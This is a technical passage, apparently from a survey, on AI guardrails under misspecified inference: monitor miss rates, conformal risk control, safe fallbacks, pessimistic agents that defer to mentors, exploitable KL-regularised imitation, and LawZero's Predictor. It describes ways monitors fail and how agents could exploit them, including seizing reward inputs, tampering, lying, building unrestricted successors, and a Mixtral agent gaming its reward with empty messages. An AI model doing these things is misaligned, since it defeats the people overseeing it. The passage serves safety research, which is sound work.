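A *posterior predictive check* compares the real data with new simulations from theories drawn from q. *An Introduction to Bayesian and Frequentist Simulation-Based Inference with Machine Learning* (2026) explains that a failure can mean either that the inference is wrong or that the simulator cannot produce such data. A guardrail would reject the inference in both cases, so it doesn't have to identify the cause. But passing the check does not validate the inference. In the three-theory example, theories 1 and 2 can reproduce the ordinary data without theory 3, so q could pass even if it left theory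 3 out.

Researchers can also change the simulator slightly and check whether the inference remains stable. *Mitigating Model Misspecification in Simulation-Based Inference for Galaxy Clustering* (2025) calls this stability a necessary condition for trusting the results. Alvey and colleagues use disagreement between separately trained networks, which is another reason to reject an inference.

Calibration tests such as expected coverage evaluate a method over many simulated data sets, so a failure casts doubt on the whole method. *Posterior SBC* (2025) adapts such a test to the data at hand. It draws theories from the posterior for the real data, simulates further data from them, repeats the inference on the real and simulated data together, and checks whether the results are calibrated. In one example, two versions of a model failed the ordinary test, but the problems disappeared once the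 test included the observed data. A guardrail that relied on the ordinary test would have rejected a sound inference. For neural networks, the adapted test adds negligible computation.

However, this test depends on draws from q, as do k̂ and the posterior predictive check, so all three can fail to detect theory 3 if q omits it.

### What a missed alarm costs

The risk from missed alarms is the product of three numbers. Suppose 1 percent of inferences are bad, the monitor misses 10 percent of the bad ones, and harm follows 20 percent of the time when it does:

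0.01 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.0002

A system that made 1,000 decisions a day would cause harm about once every five days. To reduce the risk to one in a million per decision, or about one harmful decision every three years, the system would need a monitor that misses at most 0.05 percent of bad inferences.

Testers can measure the monitor's miss rate by giving it inferences they know are bad. If it catches all n of them, we can be 95 percent confident that its miss rate is below about 3/n. Showing a miss rate below 0.05 percent therefore takes about 6,000 bad inferences with no misses. If the monitor misses one, the testers need about 9,500 in total.

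| Share of inferences that are bad | Share of bad ones missed | Risk per decision | Bad inferences needed for the test | Inferences to run to find them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 2 × 10⁻⁴ | 29 | 2,900 |
| 1% | 1% | 2 × 10⁻⁵ | 300 | 30,000 |
| 1% | 0.05% | 10⁻⁶ | 6,000 | 600,000 |
| 0.1% | 0.5% | 10⁻⁶ | 600 | 600,000 |

The last two rows show that a better algorithm does not reduce the total amount of testing. If bad inferences are ten times rarer, the monitor can miss a share of them that is ten times larger, but finding each one takes ten times as many inferences.

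This test is practical with simulated data. The testers know which theory produced the data, so they can count an inference as bad if its plausible set excludes that theory. At one minute each, 600,000 inferences take about 10,000 hours of computing. But the result applies only to the kinds of bad inference that the simulator produces. The figure of 20 percent is also uncertain. If an agent searches for actions whose danger the inference has missed, harm might follow nearly every bad inference that the monitor misses. The monitor would then have to miss no more than 0.01 percent of bad inferences, and the test would need about 30,000 of them.

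The fallback can also cause harm. Suppose the monitor catches nearly all bad inferences but also rejects 5 percent of good ones, so that the system uses the fallback for about 6 percent of decisions. If the fallback causes harm once in 10,000 uses, it alone adds a harm probability of 6 × 10⁻⁶ per decision, six times the target.

With these figures, about five in six rejections are false alarms, which can lead people to disable the monitor. Hobbs and colleagues report one pilot's view that a single unnecessary pull-up would probably make pilots switch Auto GCAS off. Its designers therefore aimed for it to act only with less than 1.5 seconds to spare, a limit based on when test pilots felt they had to pull up. By contrast, a lift door that reopens for no reason is a small nuisance, so designers can accept many false alarms to avoid hitting anyone.

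### Guarantees from labelled outcomes

Another approach ignores the accuracy of the posterior and looks at what happened when people acted on it. *Selective prediction* lets a system answer only when a confidence score is high enough. Testers fix the threshold, apply it to past cases with known outcomes, and count the errors among the cases that the system accepted. If the past cases are independent draws from the conditions of use, the count gives an upper limit on the error rate. With no errors in n accepted cases,

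error rate among accepted cases ≤ about 3/n, with 95 percent confidence

If a guardrail accepts 8,000 of 10,000 past actions and none caused harm, the rate of harm among accepted actions is below about 0.04 percent. Showing that the rate is below one in a million would take about 3 million accepted actions without harm. Testers who want to choose the best of 100 thresholds after seeing the data must allow for 100 chances of being wrong, so they need about 2.5 times as many cases.

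*Conformal risk control* chooses the threshold automatically. Let λ be the guardrail's level of caution, and let the loss for an action be 1 if the guardrail accepts it and harm follows, and 0 otherwise. Given n past actions with known outcomes, the method picks the lowest λ for which

(number of harmful actions accepted + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α

*Conformal Risk Control* (2022) proves that the expected loss on the next action is then at most α if, among other conditions, more caution never increases the loss and the loss is always at most α at the highest level of caution. A guardrail that blocks everything at the highest level meets these two conditions if blocking is harmless.

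In the proof, we first suppose that we know the outcome of the next action, so we can choose the lowest λ that keeps the average loss over all n + 1 actions at or below α. If the new action is equally likely to be any of the n + 1, its expected loss is also at most α. We don't actually know its outcome, so the formula adds the largest possible loss, 1. This can only raise λ, and a higher λ is more cautious and never increases the loss.

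With 10,000 past actions and α = 0.001, the guardrail can be relaxed as long as it would have accepted no more than nine harmful ones. With α = 10⁻⁶, it needs at least 999,999 past actions and must accept none of the harmful ones. With fewer past actions, no level of caution satisfies the formula, so the guardrail must block everything.

Neither theorem requires a correct posterior or a complete set of theories. The guarantee holds even if the harm estimate comes from a q that has lost theory 3. A poor estimate only makes the guardrail less useful. If 1 percent of actions are harmful and the estimate is no better than a random number, the guardrail must block about 90 percent of all actions to meet a limit of 0.001.

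Selective prediction limits the rate of harm among accepted actions, while the loss above counts harm among all actions. If the guardrail accepts only a tenth of actions, an overall harm rate of 0.1 percent can mean that 1 percent of accepted actions cause harm.

### Exchangeability and rare catastrophes

Conformal risk control assumes that the past cases and the new one are *exchangeable*. *NL2RCtrl* (2026), which applies the method to controllers generated from written requirements, defines this to mean that the joint probability of the cases does not depend on their order. If somebody shuffled the cases, nobody could tell from the cases themselves which one was new. Independent draws from one unchanging source are exchangeable.

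If exactly one of n + 1 exchangeable cases is a catastrophe, the chance that the new case is the catastrophe is 1/(n + 1). The theorem depends on this reasoning, which is hard to defend for an unprecedented catastrophe. When an AI system gains a new ability or starts a new kind of work, the latest case may be much more dangerous than the earlier ones. An agent that learns which actions the guardrail accepts also changes the mix of proposals after calibration.

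A shift of 0.001 in total variation distance can raise a very low risk limit, such as one in a million, to about one in a thousand. *Non-Exchangeable Conformal Risk Control* (2023) proposes a version of conformal risk control for data that are not exchangeable, but no method can estimate the frequency of a new kind of catastrophe from records that contain none.

Labels are also hard to obtain, because judging whether the guardrail was right to block an action requires knowing what the action would have done. Nobody can carry out a million possibly catastrophic actions to find out. A simulator can supply the outcomes, but then the guarantee applies only to the simulator, and misspecification becomes a problem again.

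As with conformal prediction, the guarantee holds only on average. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) states that this average is over both the calibration data and the new case, so an unlucky calibration set can produce a guardrail that is too lenient.

Conformal risk control therefore works well for frequent, minor harms that people can record, such as a software agent's failed changes. For rare catastrophes, it can limit the rate of milder incidents that might give warning, but somebody would have to show how these incidents relate to the catastrophe.

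### No safe default, or no time to switch

All these schemes need a fallback that is safe when the monitor switches to it. Auto GCAS must not act during landing or aerial refuelling, when the aircraft is flying too slowly, or when a subsystem it depends on has failed, so the aircraft has no automatic protection in those situations. Its designers ranked doing no harm and not interfering with the pilot above preventing collisions.

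Stopping is a natural fallback for a car or a rover, but a fixed-wing aeroplane has to keep moving, so its fallback may be to circle in a safe place. Even for a car, stopping can be dangerous in fast traffic. An earlier design that Bansal and colleagues build on could only order a full stop. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) points out that a vehicle can avoid every collision and still lose the ability to complete its task, which is also a harm if the task is to take a patient to hospital. An AI agent that stops halfway through a database change may leave the data in a worse state than if it had finished or never started.

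Without a safe fallback, conformal risk control loses its simple guarantee, because more caution can then increase the loss. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) proves a weaker limit for this situation, with extra risk on the order of √(log m / n), where m is the number of caution levels and n the number of past cases. With 100 levels and a million cases, that is about 0.002, far too much for a target of one in a million. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) instead bases the guarantee on stability, meaning how little the chosen setting depends on any one case.

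The monitor must also detect the problem, and the fallback must finish, before the system leaves the recoverable region. At its top speed of 3 metres per second, the rover travels 30 centimetres between laser scans. The pendulum's network has 4 milliseconds to respond, and the slowest of 10,000 measured responses took 3.98 milliseconds. Posterior inference can be far slower. GuBPI needed 84 minutes for the lost pedestrian problem. A guardrail could delay a software release that long, but not a car's response.

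Hobbs and colleagues describe a way to prepare the fallback in advance. The system starts a new plan only after checking that it leads to a safe state. If the planner later fails to find another acceptable plan, the system continues with the last plan that passed the check. Similarly, an AI agent could take a step only when it has a tested way to undo it. This doesn't help with irreversible actions, such as publishing a dangerous secret. The guardrail has to reject these beforehand, because no fallback can reverse one that it misses.

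## Pessimistic agents that hand control to a mentor

A pull-up or an emergency stop works as a fallback when engineers know what kind of trouble to expect. An AI agent in an open-ended environment may need a more flexible fallback, such as a *mentor*, a trusted person or policy that can take over in any situation. Two theoretical papers each combine a mentor with Bayesian pessimism and prove that the agent avoids causing unprecedented events, whether or not anyone has defined them as harmful. Both proofs use exact Bayesian inference.

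### Planning for the worst of the leading models

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, study a reinforcement learner, which is an agent that chooses actions to collect rewards. After each action it receives an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. Its theories are world models that give probabilities for the next observation and reward, based on the history so far. The *value* of a policy in a world model is the expected weighted average of future rewards, where each step counts γ times as much as the step before. With γ = 0.99, the agent looks roughly 100 steps ahead.

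A pessimism parameter β sets how many world models the agent considers. The agent adds models in order of posterior weight, starting with the highest, until their total weight exceeds β. It then picks the policy with the highest worst-case value across these models.

In the three-theory example, β = 0.95 gives a set containing theories 1 and 2, and β = 0.995 adds theory 3. Any model with a posterior above 1 − β is in the set, so 1 − β has much the same role as α in the plausible set. If the agent used the approximate posterior q, which gives theory 3 no weight, no β below 1 would add theory 3.

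Pessimism discourages exploration, so the agent sometimes lets the mentor act. To decide when, it samples one world model and one model of the mentor from its posteriors and computes the value the mentor would achieve under these models. It defers to the mentor if this value exceeds the worst-case value of its own best policy by more than a random positive margin, or if that worst-case value is zero.

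Keeping rival models in the set discourages tampering, as with the harm sensor that an agent could disable. Cohen and Hutter describe an operator who enters the agent's rewards at a keyboard. An ordinary Bayesian agent might seize the keyboard to find out whether rewards depend on the operator's satisfaction or only on what is typed. A pessimistic agent with both models in its set would expect little reward from seizing it.

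### A twin model that predicts disaster

The safety theorem concerns an event E, which can be any property of the history up to and including the latest action. Let μ be the true world model. Its *twin*, μ_E, makes the same predictions as μ until E happens, and then predicts zero reward forever. If w(μ_E) is the twin's prior, Cohen and Hutter's theorem says that

probability that the agent is ever the first to cause E ≤ (1 − β) / w(μ_E)

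Until E happens, no observation can change the ratio between the posteriors of μ and its twin. By the supermartingale argument behind the harm bound, the posterior of μ is unlikely ever to lose most of its initial weight, so the same is true of the twin. If β is close enough to 1, the twin therefore stays in the set, and any action that triggers E has a worst-case value of zero. The agent then chooses another action, or defers to the mentor if every action has a worst-case value of zero.

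The theorem assumes that the agent's class contains both the true world model and its twin, each with positive prior weight. Cohen and Hutter ensure that the twin is in the class by including every world model that a computer can run within certain limits on time and memory. The theorem then covers the events that a computer can recognise within similar limits. To conclude that E will probably never happen, we must also trust the mentor never to cause it.

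Designers don't have to describe E, so the theorem covers catastrophes nobody has thought of. But it applies only at the moment of action. If an action leads to disaster a year later, the relevant event is "the agent has just taken an action that will lead to disaster", which may take far more computation to recognise.

The required pessimism can be extreme. Suppose the prior halves for every bit of a model's length, the true model has 100 bits, and the twin needs 20 more to describe E. The twin's prior is then 2⁻¹²⁰, and a 99 percent guarantee requires 1 − β below about 7.5 × 10⁻³⁹. Cohen and Hutter point out that the mentor could act alone for a while before the agent starts, so that the true model gains weight. If its weight rises to 0.5, the twin's rises to 0.5 × 2⁻²⁰, and 1 − β can be as large as 4.8 × 10⁻⁹. Further data would barely help, because a history without E never lowers the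 twin's weight relative to the true model's.

### Matching the mentor

Cohen and Hutter also prove that the value of the agent's policy eventually matches or exceeds that of the mentor's, while the probability of deferring falls towards zero. The proof assumes that the agent's class of mentor models includes the mentor's true policy and that the true rewards stay above some positive minimum. It relies on all the leading world models converging to the truth about the consequences of what the agent actually does. As long as the mentor seems able to do much better, the agent keeps deferring and learns from the results.

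The agent can also surpass its mentor. In one example, the mentor flips a fair coin to choose between heads, which gives a reward of 1, and tails, which gives 0.5. In the long run, the agent chooses heads more than half the time, whatever its β.

These results give no deadline, and Cohen and Hutter explain that no general limit on lost reward is possible, because general environments can contain traps from which no agent can recover. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024) proves that, in general, any algorithm that consults the mentor in a vanishing share of steps can do arbitrarily badly in the worst case, even if the mentor can always avoid catastrophe. This is consistent with the theorem about E, because β in that theorem depends on the prior weight of the true world model, and a worst case can include worlds to which the agent gives almost no weight. The 2024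 paper also gets a positive result by assuming that knowledge about one situation carries over to similar ones.

### Golden Handcuffs

Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, design a simpler agent that maximises the posterior average of value rather than a worst case over a set. Its world models allow rewards as low as −L, where L is large, although the true rewards always lie between 0 and 1. After a long run of good rewards, the agent therefore has little to gain from a novel scheme under these models, and much to lose.

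A mentor takes over in two situations:

- **Safety:** if the highest value the agent can expect is −1 or lower, a mentor chooses the next action.
- **Exploration:** at step t, with probability t^(−1/3), a randomly chosen mentor takes over for ln t / (6(1 − γ)) steps.

The agent's prior covers every world model that a computer program can express, with less weight for longer programs. Some of these programs copy another model's predictions until a simple event occurs, and then produce a reward of −L forever. Let p be the posterior probability that such a permanent loss has just begun. The agent's expected value is then at most

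1 − (L + 1) p

This is −1 or lower if p is at least 2/(L + 1). With L = 2²⁰ (about a million), a probability of two in a million is enough for the agent to call a mentor.

Let K(E) be the length in bits of the shortest program that recognises the event E. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that if

L ≥ 2^(K(E) + C)

the agent's own policy never triggers E until a mentor has done so. C is a constant that does not depend on E or L. Unlike the theorem about the twin, this result has no probability of failure, and the required L does not depend on how complicated the world is.

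A larger L also restricts later occurrences of E. If L is 1,000 times the required minimum, the agent's own policy cannot cause any of the first 36 occurrences. This can help if a mentor makes a single mistake.

The rule also blocks good events. If an achievement has a short description and is beyond the mentors' abilities, the agent cannot be the first to reach it. Even the passing of time can count as novelty, because "the millionth step" has a short description. Ebtekar and Cohen also warn that the agent might build a successor that lacks this restriction and that a mentor might be unable to stop. Safety also depends on the mentors coping with whatever situation the agent leaves them in.

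### Seven billion deferrals

Ebtekar and Cohen limit the expected number of steps at which the safety rule calls a mentor:

expected safety deferrals ≤ L / (1 − γ) × ln(1/w)

Here w is the prior of the true world model. For L = 2²⁰, γ = 0.99 and a 100-bit true model, this is 1,048,576 × 100 × 69.3, or about 7.3 billion deferrals. At one step per second, they would take 230 years.

This is only an upper limit on the number of deferrals. Whenever the agent gives a negative reward some probability and none arrives, the evidence on average shifts towards the true model. The total shift cannot exceed ln(1/w) on average, which limits how much probability the agent can keep giving to negative rewards that never arrive. Each deferral requires a probability of negative reward of at least about 1/L, and the agent would reach the limit only if the probability were near that minimum at nearly every deferral.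 If the typical probability were 1,000 times larger, the limit would be about 7 million. The formula also doesn't determine when the deferrals happen.

Protection against more complicated events raises the limit quickly, because each extra bit in the description of E doubles the required L.

| L | Largest K(E) + C covered | Limit on expected safety deferrals |
|---|---|---|
| 2¹⁰ | 10 bits | 7.1 million |
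| 2²⁰ | 20 bits | 7.3 billion |
| 2³⁰ | 30 bits | 7.4 trillion |
| 2¹⁰⁰ | 100 bits | 8.8 × 10³³ |

A program that recognises a real catastrophe, such as the release of a dangerous pathogen, would probably need far more than 100 bits.

Exploration adds deferrals whose number does not depend on L. With γ = 0.99, a mentor acts about 70 percent of the time around the millionth step, 26 percent around the billionth and 4 percent around the trillionth. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that this share falls to zero, but a trillion steps at one per second would take about 32,000 years.

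They also prove that the agent learns to compete with its best mentor. Among the first T steps, the number at which that mentor's policy would do noticeably better grows more slowly than T^(2/3 + ε) for any positive ε. The proof bounds the sum of the squared shortfalls in value. That sum cannot exceed T, because no shortfall is larger than 1, so the bound is informative only when it is below T. The constants in the proof are so large that, with one mentor and the same figures as before, this happens only after about 3 × 10⁴³ steps. The agent might learn much faster, but the theorem does not show that it does.

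### What an approximation could lose

Both safety results require disaster models to keep a small but positive weight. If an approximation underweights the twin by some factor, 1 − β must shrink by that factor, as α must in the plausible set. For the Golden Handcuffs agent, L must grow by the same factor, and so does the limit on safety deferrals. If the approximation drops the disaster models entirely, no β below 1 and no finite L can restore the protection.

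Ordinary data would not reveal this loss, because the disaster models make the same predictions as harmless ones until the event occurs. The agent's real experience would contain no reward of −L, so a neural network trained only on that experience would have no data to support predicting one. At L = 2²⁰, removing a probability of two in a million could disable the safety rule, and an approximation that is excellent by most standards can still make an error of that size.

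Cohen and Hutter's safety theorem requires realizability, meaning that the true world model is in the agent's model class, because they construct the twin from that model. The safety corollary for Golden Handcuffs requires exact inference but not realizability. The limits on deferrals and lost reward do require realizability, so without it the agent might defer indefinitely or perform badly.

The Golden Handcuffs agent cannot do exact inference because its posterior includes every program, and no general method can determine whether a program that has not yet produced a prediction ever will. Running more programs for longer raises a lower bound on the total probability of the data, but no general method can compute how far that bound is below the true total. So no general method can certify an error bound that shrinks to zero, even with unlimited running time.

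Cohen and Hutter give an algorithm for a restricted version of their agent. It examines world models in order of prior weight and treats all unexamined models as fitting the data perfectly, much as GuBPI counts unexplored runs as harmful. It stops when the examined models provably cover more than β of the posterior. The certificate is sound but requires an enormous amount of computation. If the data have a probability of 2⁻¹⁰⁰ under a dominant 100-bit model, the algorithm must continue until the unexamined prior weight is below 2⁻²⁰⁰, which could mean examining 10⁶⁰ programs. It then plans by listing every possible future. With γ = 0.99, a tolerance of 0.01 and only two possible actions, observations and rewards per step, there are more than 10⁴¹⁴ futures.

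Nobody has shown which practical approximations would keep these guarantees. Cohen and Hutter hope that some will, and Ebtekar and Cohen suggest adapting neural networks, which may share the universal prior's preference for simplicity. Cohen (2023), in *Pessimistic Bayesianism for conservative optimization and imitation*, concludes that his pessimistic agents need more efficient ways to measure uncertainty. He offers a faster version of Gaussian process regression, a Bayesian method for fitting curves. Its computing time grows almost in proportion to the number of data points instead of with the cube of that number, but it does not search a class of world programs.

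### When imitation allows too much

Developers of language models use a simpler way to keep an agent near trusted behaviour. They train a base policy to imitate people, then train a copy of it to earn rewards while penalising the copy's KL divergence from the base policy. *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) shows why this may fail if the base policy is a Bayesian imitator.

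Suppose people never take a certain action, but the imitator gives it a probability of 0.5 percent because it cannot rule the action out. An agent that takes the action 0.5 percent of the time has zero divergence from the imitator and infinite divergence from the people.

The problem can be much worse in new situations. For every model of the people, there is a variant that behaves identically until a simple unprecedented event E and then pursues maximum reward. Both fit past behaviour equally well. If the variant takes Δ more bits to describe, the imitator gives it at least 2^(−Δ) times the weight of the original. An agent can therefore wait for E and then pursue maximum reward, with a total divergence of at most Δ bits. More training data makes simple unprecedented events rarer, but Cohen and colleagues prove that this happens extraordinarily slowly.

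The variant is structured like Cohen and Hutter's agent, but while an unrefuted model of disaster discourages their agent from taking a new action, an unrefuted model of human behaviour makes one acceptable to the variant.

Cohen and colleagues tested part of this argument with the language model Mixtral. An agent played a teacher and earned reward when a simulated student's replies sounded positive. They limited its total divergence from the base model to 10 or 20 nats per conversation. With the 20-nat limit, the agent learned to send empty messages. The student then sent empty replies too, which the scoring system rated as neutral (0.5 out of 1). The first few empty messages used up much of the allowed divergence. Later ones added little because the base model, given the pattern so far, assigned them a high probability.

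With 10 nats, the agent used the same strategy with moderate success. The agent can always show a behaviour and stay within 10 nats only if the base model gives that behaviour a probability of at least about 1 in 22,000. The researchers doubt that teachers in real conversations repeatedly say nothing even that often. GPT-3.5, used as a judge, preferred the original model's conversations to the 10-nat agent's 85 percent of the time and to the 20-nat agent's 89 percent of the time. In this experiment, an agent exploited a simple behaviour that an imitator had failed to rule out, but Mixtral is not an exact Bayesian imitator, and silence was not a catastrophe.

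The proposed remedy is the cautious imitator from *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*. It gives each action the lowest probability that any plausible model of the demonstrator gives it. If one model gives two actions probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, and another gives both 0.5, the imitator uses 0.5 and 0.3 and asks for help with the remaining probability of 0.2. As long as the true model is among the plausible ones, an agent's divergence from the demonstrator cannot exceed its divergence from this imitator.

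This restores the guarantee only if the plausible set is correct, and Cohen and colleagues have no practical way to compute it. They suggest using an ensemble as a possible step, but where a catastrophe could happen, they are reluctant to endorse the ensemble without a strong argument that it covers every relevant peak of the posterior.

### An adversary that searches for bad news

In *Safety cases for Pessimism*, Cohen proposes training a second system, the Adversary, to find the pessimistic world models. The Adversary tries to produce a model that makes the agent's rewards as low as possible, but the model must still predict past observations and rewards almost as well as the best model available. The agent then trains inside that model, which Cohen calls Adversaryland.

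In the three-theory example with equal priors, theory 3 makes the data 90 times less likely than theory 1 does, a difference of 4.5 nats in predictive loss. The limit therefore allows an Adversary to choose theory 3 if its margin is 5 nats, but not if it is 4. As in the likelihood test of Kirschner and colleagues, errors in the posterior weights don't matter, but the Adversary still has to find theory 3.

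Cohen uses the method to argue that an agent would not lie. Suppose the training data contain many lies, all of which led to minimal reward. The Adversary can then choose a model that punishes all lies, including subtle ones that no person has encountered. The agent can try such lies in Adversaryland and learn that they fail. Even if the most likely world model punishes only lies that people can detect, the agent plans as though every lie will be punished. The same argument applies to tampering with feedback.

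Cohen applies the idea to a standard puzzle about finding out what an AI system knows. A diamond sits in a vault, and a program must report whether it is still there. One program might report what the system knows, while another predicts what a person watching the video would say. Both can match the training labels, but only the first detects a theft that the video hides. Cohen suggests considering several such programs and raising the alarm if any reports that the diamond is gone.

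Both arguments fail if the search fails. A search that misses the worst theory always makes actions look safer, as it does in a guardrail. If none of the reporting programs uses the information the system has, all of them may report that the diamond is safe.

Training also tends to push the agent towards these gaps. If the Adversary's model assigns low rewards to most lies but not to one type, the agent will tend to learn that type because it brings the highest reward. Developers could run the Adversary again on the agent's chosen plan before the agent carries it out. This should remove some gaps, though it could not prove that none remain. Cohen notes that the training process pushes the Adversary towards lower rewards, but this does not show that the Adversary reaches the lowest reward the data allow.

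He expects excessive pessimism to cause only a mild failure, because an agent that sees danger everywhere does too little. To reduce this inaction, he would make the agent pessimistic only about selected questions, such as whether a statement is a lie. If an Adversary misses a danger, the agent instead acts with too much confidence.

### World models that leave part of the world open

Pessimism about complete world models does not solve misspecification. An agent whose hypotheses include every computable world may still live in a world it cannot represent, for example one that contains the uncomputable agent itself. Kosoy and Pathak (2026), in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, note that realizability fails when the environment contains other agents as capable as the learner. *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* introduces infra-Bayesianism, a framework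 designed for agents whose prior cannot include the true environment.

An infra-Bayesian hypothesis describes only part of the world. It specifies a set of probability distributions, and the agent plans for the worst one. For example, a hypothesis might fix the average total of two outcomes without specifying how it divides between them. The world can behave in any way consistent with that total, even if no computer could fully describe its behaviour. The agent still needs a hypothesis that is correct about the part it describes, but this is a much weaker requirement than a complete and correct world model.

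Kosoy and Pathak study a bandit in which each hypothesis sets linear conditions on the average outcome of every action. An adversary can choose any outcome distribution that meets the true conditions. The learner aims for the reward that someone who knew those conditions could guarantee. Kosoy and Pathak give a polynomial-time algorithm whose total shortfall from that reward grows roughly as the square root of the number of rounds. They also show that several small generalisations are NP-hard, so relaxing realizability doesn't remove the computational problem.

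Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) built the first working infra-Bayesian reinforcement learner in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*. In one test, agents choose between two arms that give a reward of 1 with probabilities of 0.3 and 0.7. In risky worlds, the better arm can also cause a loss of 1,000. Unlike the Bayesian agents, the infra-Bayesian agent does not assign a probability to whether the world is risky.

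| Risky worlds | Agent | Catastrophe rate | Median lost reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, expects 99% | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, expects 1% | 65% | 610 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian, expects 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 |

The infra-Bayesian agent does as well as a Bayesian agent with the right prior when most worlds are risky, but gives up about 100 times as much reward when most are safe. Every agent in this test considers both safe and risky worlds, so the experiment measures the effect of a bad prior, not of a missing theory.

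Another test comes closer to misspecification. An unknown and possibly adversarial process chooses each arm's payout probability anew at every step, between 0.3 and 0.7 for one arm and between 0.4 and 0.8 for the other. The infra-Bayesian agent always picks the second arm, which guarantees an average of at least 0.4. It does so even if the first arm has paid more for a long time, because the stated ranges don't guarantee that this will last. If the ranges are wrong, the agent is no longer guaranteed that average.

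The implementation works only with small sets of hypotheses and on problems whose state doesn't change. It finds the worst case by storing every extreme point of the agent's set of distributions. How to scale this to larger problems is an open question.

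## Margins and abstention in LawZero's Scientist AI Predictor

LawZero, a non-profit in Montreal, wants to build a guardrail for the AI systems that companies already sell. The guardrail must estimate harm in almost any situation, so it has to rely on an approximate posterior. Bengio founded LawZero in June 2025 with $40 million from philanthropic backers, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, which he co-wrote earlier that year, proposed a "Scientist AI" that would explain and predict the world without pursuing goals in it.

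*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, which LawZero released in the summer of 2026, is the most developed version of this plan. It argues that a neural network called the Predictor would be accurate and safe. The paper relies on safety margins and withholding doubtful answers to allow for inference error, but doesn't show how large the margins must be.

### How the Predictor answers a question

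In the training data, direct measurements, executed computations and proofs count as facts. Most other text counts only as evidence that somebody made a claim. If somebody writes on a website that the Earth is flat, the data record that they wrote it, and the claim itself remains a hypothesis.

The theories are causal models of the world, and the prior favours those with short descriptions. Bayes' rule combines this prior with n training records to give the exact posterior, P_n. The Predictor, Q, takes a context x and a statement y and returns an estimate of P_n(y | x), the probability that y is true given x.

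The Predictor can answer directly, or it can average over possible explanations. To average, the system uses a second network, called the Explainer, to propose statements that may matter. If the question is whether a software update will cause an outage, the Explainer might propose that the update deletes a file other programs need. The system draws truth values for these statements from the Predictor's probabilities, runs the Predictor with those values to get an answer, and averages the answers over many draws.

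The average can include only theories the Explainer proposes. If the Explainer never proposes theory 3 from the three-theory example, no number of draws will add it to the average.

### Comparing an answer with silence

Releasing a prediction can itself cause harm, for example by telling someone how to make a weapon. The guardrail therefore compares two probabilities of a harmful event H: one if the system releases its answer, and one if it returns the symbol *noprediction*. It compares them in log-odds, where the log-odds of a probability p are ln[p / (1 − p)]:

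excess = log-odds of H after release − log-odds of H after noprediction

A negative excess counts as zero. If the excess reaches a threshold, the system withholds the answer. To judge another AI's actions in the same way, it needs a cautious default action in place of silence.

Suppose the default in the three-theory example has a harm probability of 0.001 under every theory. The exact posterior gives the proposed action an average harm probability of 0.0087, an excess of 2.2. The approximation that lost theory 3 gives 0.0027, an excess of 1.0. At a threshold of 1.5, the guardrail would block the action under P_n and allow it under Q.

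Even the exact figure is an average over theories, whereas the harm bound takes the highest value among a set of plausible theories. If theory 3 is true, the excess is 7.3.

The excess measures relative change. Raising the probability of harm from one in a million to ten in a million gives an excess of 2.3, while raising it from 10 to 15 percent gives only 0.46. A network that answers 0.5 to every question gives every action an excess of zero, so the guardrail would let everything through. The guardrail therefore allows harmful actions when the network has learned nothing about the danger.

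### A margin of unknown size

Claim 4.18 of the paper describes how to make decisions about P_n when only Q is available. Suppose that Q is within d of P_n on more than a share 1 − β of queries. On those queries,

if l + d < Q(y | x) < h − d, then l < P_n(y | x) < h

If Q is within d of P_n, then P_n lies between Q − d and Q + d. Only the upper end matters for a limit h on the probability of harm, so the guardrail can accept an action if Q + d is below h.

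The result is reliable only if the value used for d is at least as large as the actual error. In the three-theory example, a designer who believed that d was 0.001 would compute 0.0027 + 0.001 = 0.0037 and accept the action at a limit of 0.005. The exact average is 0.0087, so the actual error is 0.006.

The paper takes d from Assumption 4.13, under which the Predictor converges to P_n as training continues. This means that some sequence of margins shrinks to zero, and so does the share of queries whose error exceeds the current margin. The assumption does not specify how fast this happens. A margin of 1/ln t after t training steps would satisfy it, but would not fall to 0.01 until about 3 × 10⁴³ steps. The paper leaves measuring this computational uncertainty to future work and suggests building an estimator of the error so that the guardrail's threshold could adapt.

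The paper requires a loss that is zero only when Q equals P_n, but it doesn't specify one, so it has no formula that turns a loss into a margin. With a specific loss, the training objective might provide a margin. For example, if the loss were the average squared difference between Q and P_n, and someone proved that it was at most 10⁻⁶, then by Markov's inequality the error could exceed 0.01 on at most 1 percent of queries.

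The guardrail could also ask the Predictor about P_n itself. Given the data and the prior, "the posterior probability of harm is below 0.005" is a mathematical statement that is either true or false. If the Predictor gives it a middling probability, this reflects a lack of computation, and the guardrail can abstain. But the same network supplies both answers, so a network that has lost theory 3 would probably also give this statement a high probability.

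### Why rare harms need a margin in log-odds

A margin that adds a fixed amount to every probability is useless for rare harms, because a margin of 0.01 rejects every action when the harm limit is below 0.01. A margin in log-odds instead allows for the odds being wrong by a fixed factor, which is 2 for a margin of 0.69 and 10 for a margin of 2.3.

| Limit on the exact posterior probability of harm | Additive margin of 0.01: accept if Q is below | Odds wrong by up to a factor of 2: accept if Q is below | Odds wrong by up to a factor of 10: accept if Q is below |
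|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.026 | 0.0052 |
| 0.005 | Never | 0.0025 | 0.0005 |
| 10⁻⁶ | Never | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻⁷ |

In the three-theory example, the additive margin must be at least 0.006 to cover the error, so at a limit of 0.005 it rejects every action. A log-odds margin of 1.2 also covers the error. It rejects the dangerous action but still accepts any action whose estimated harm probability is below about 0.0015.

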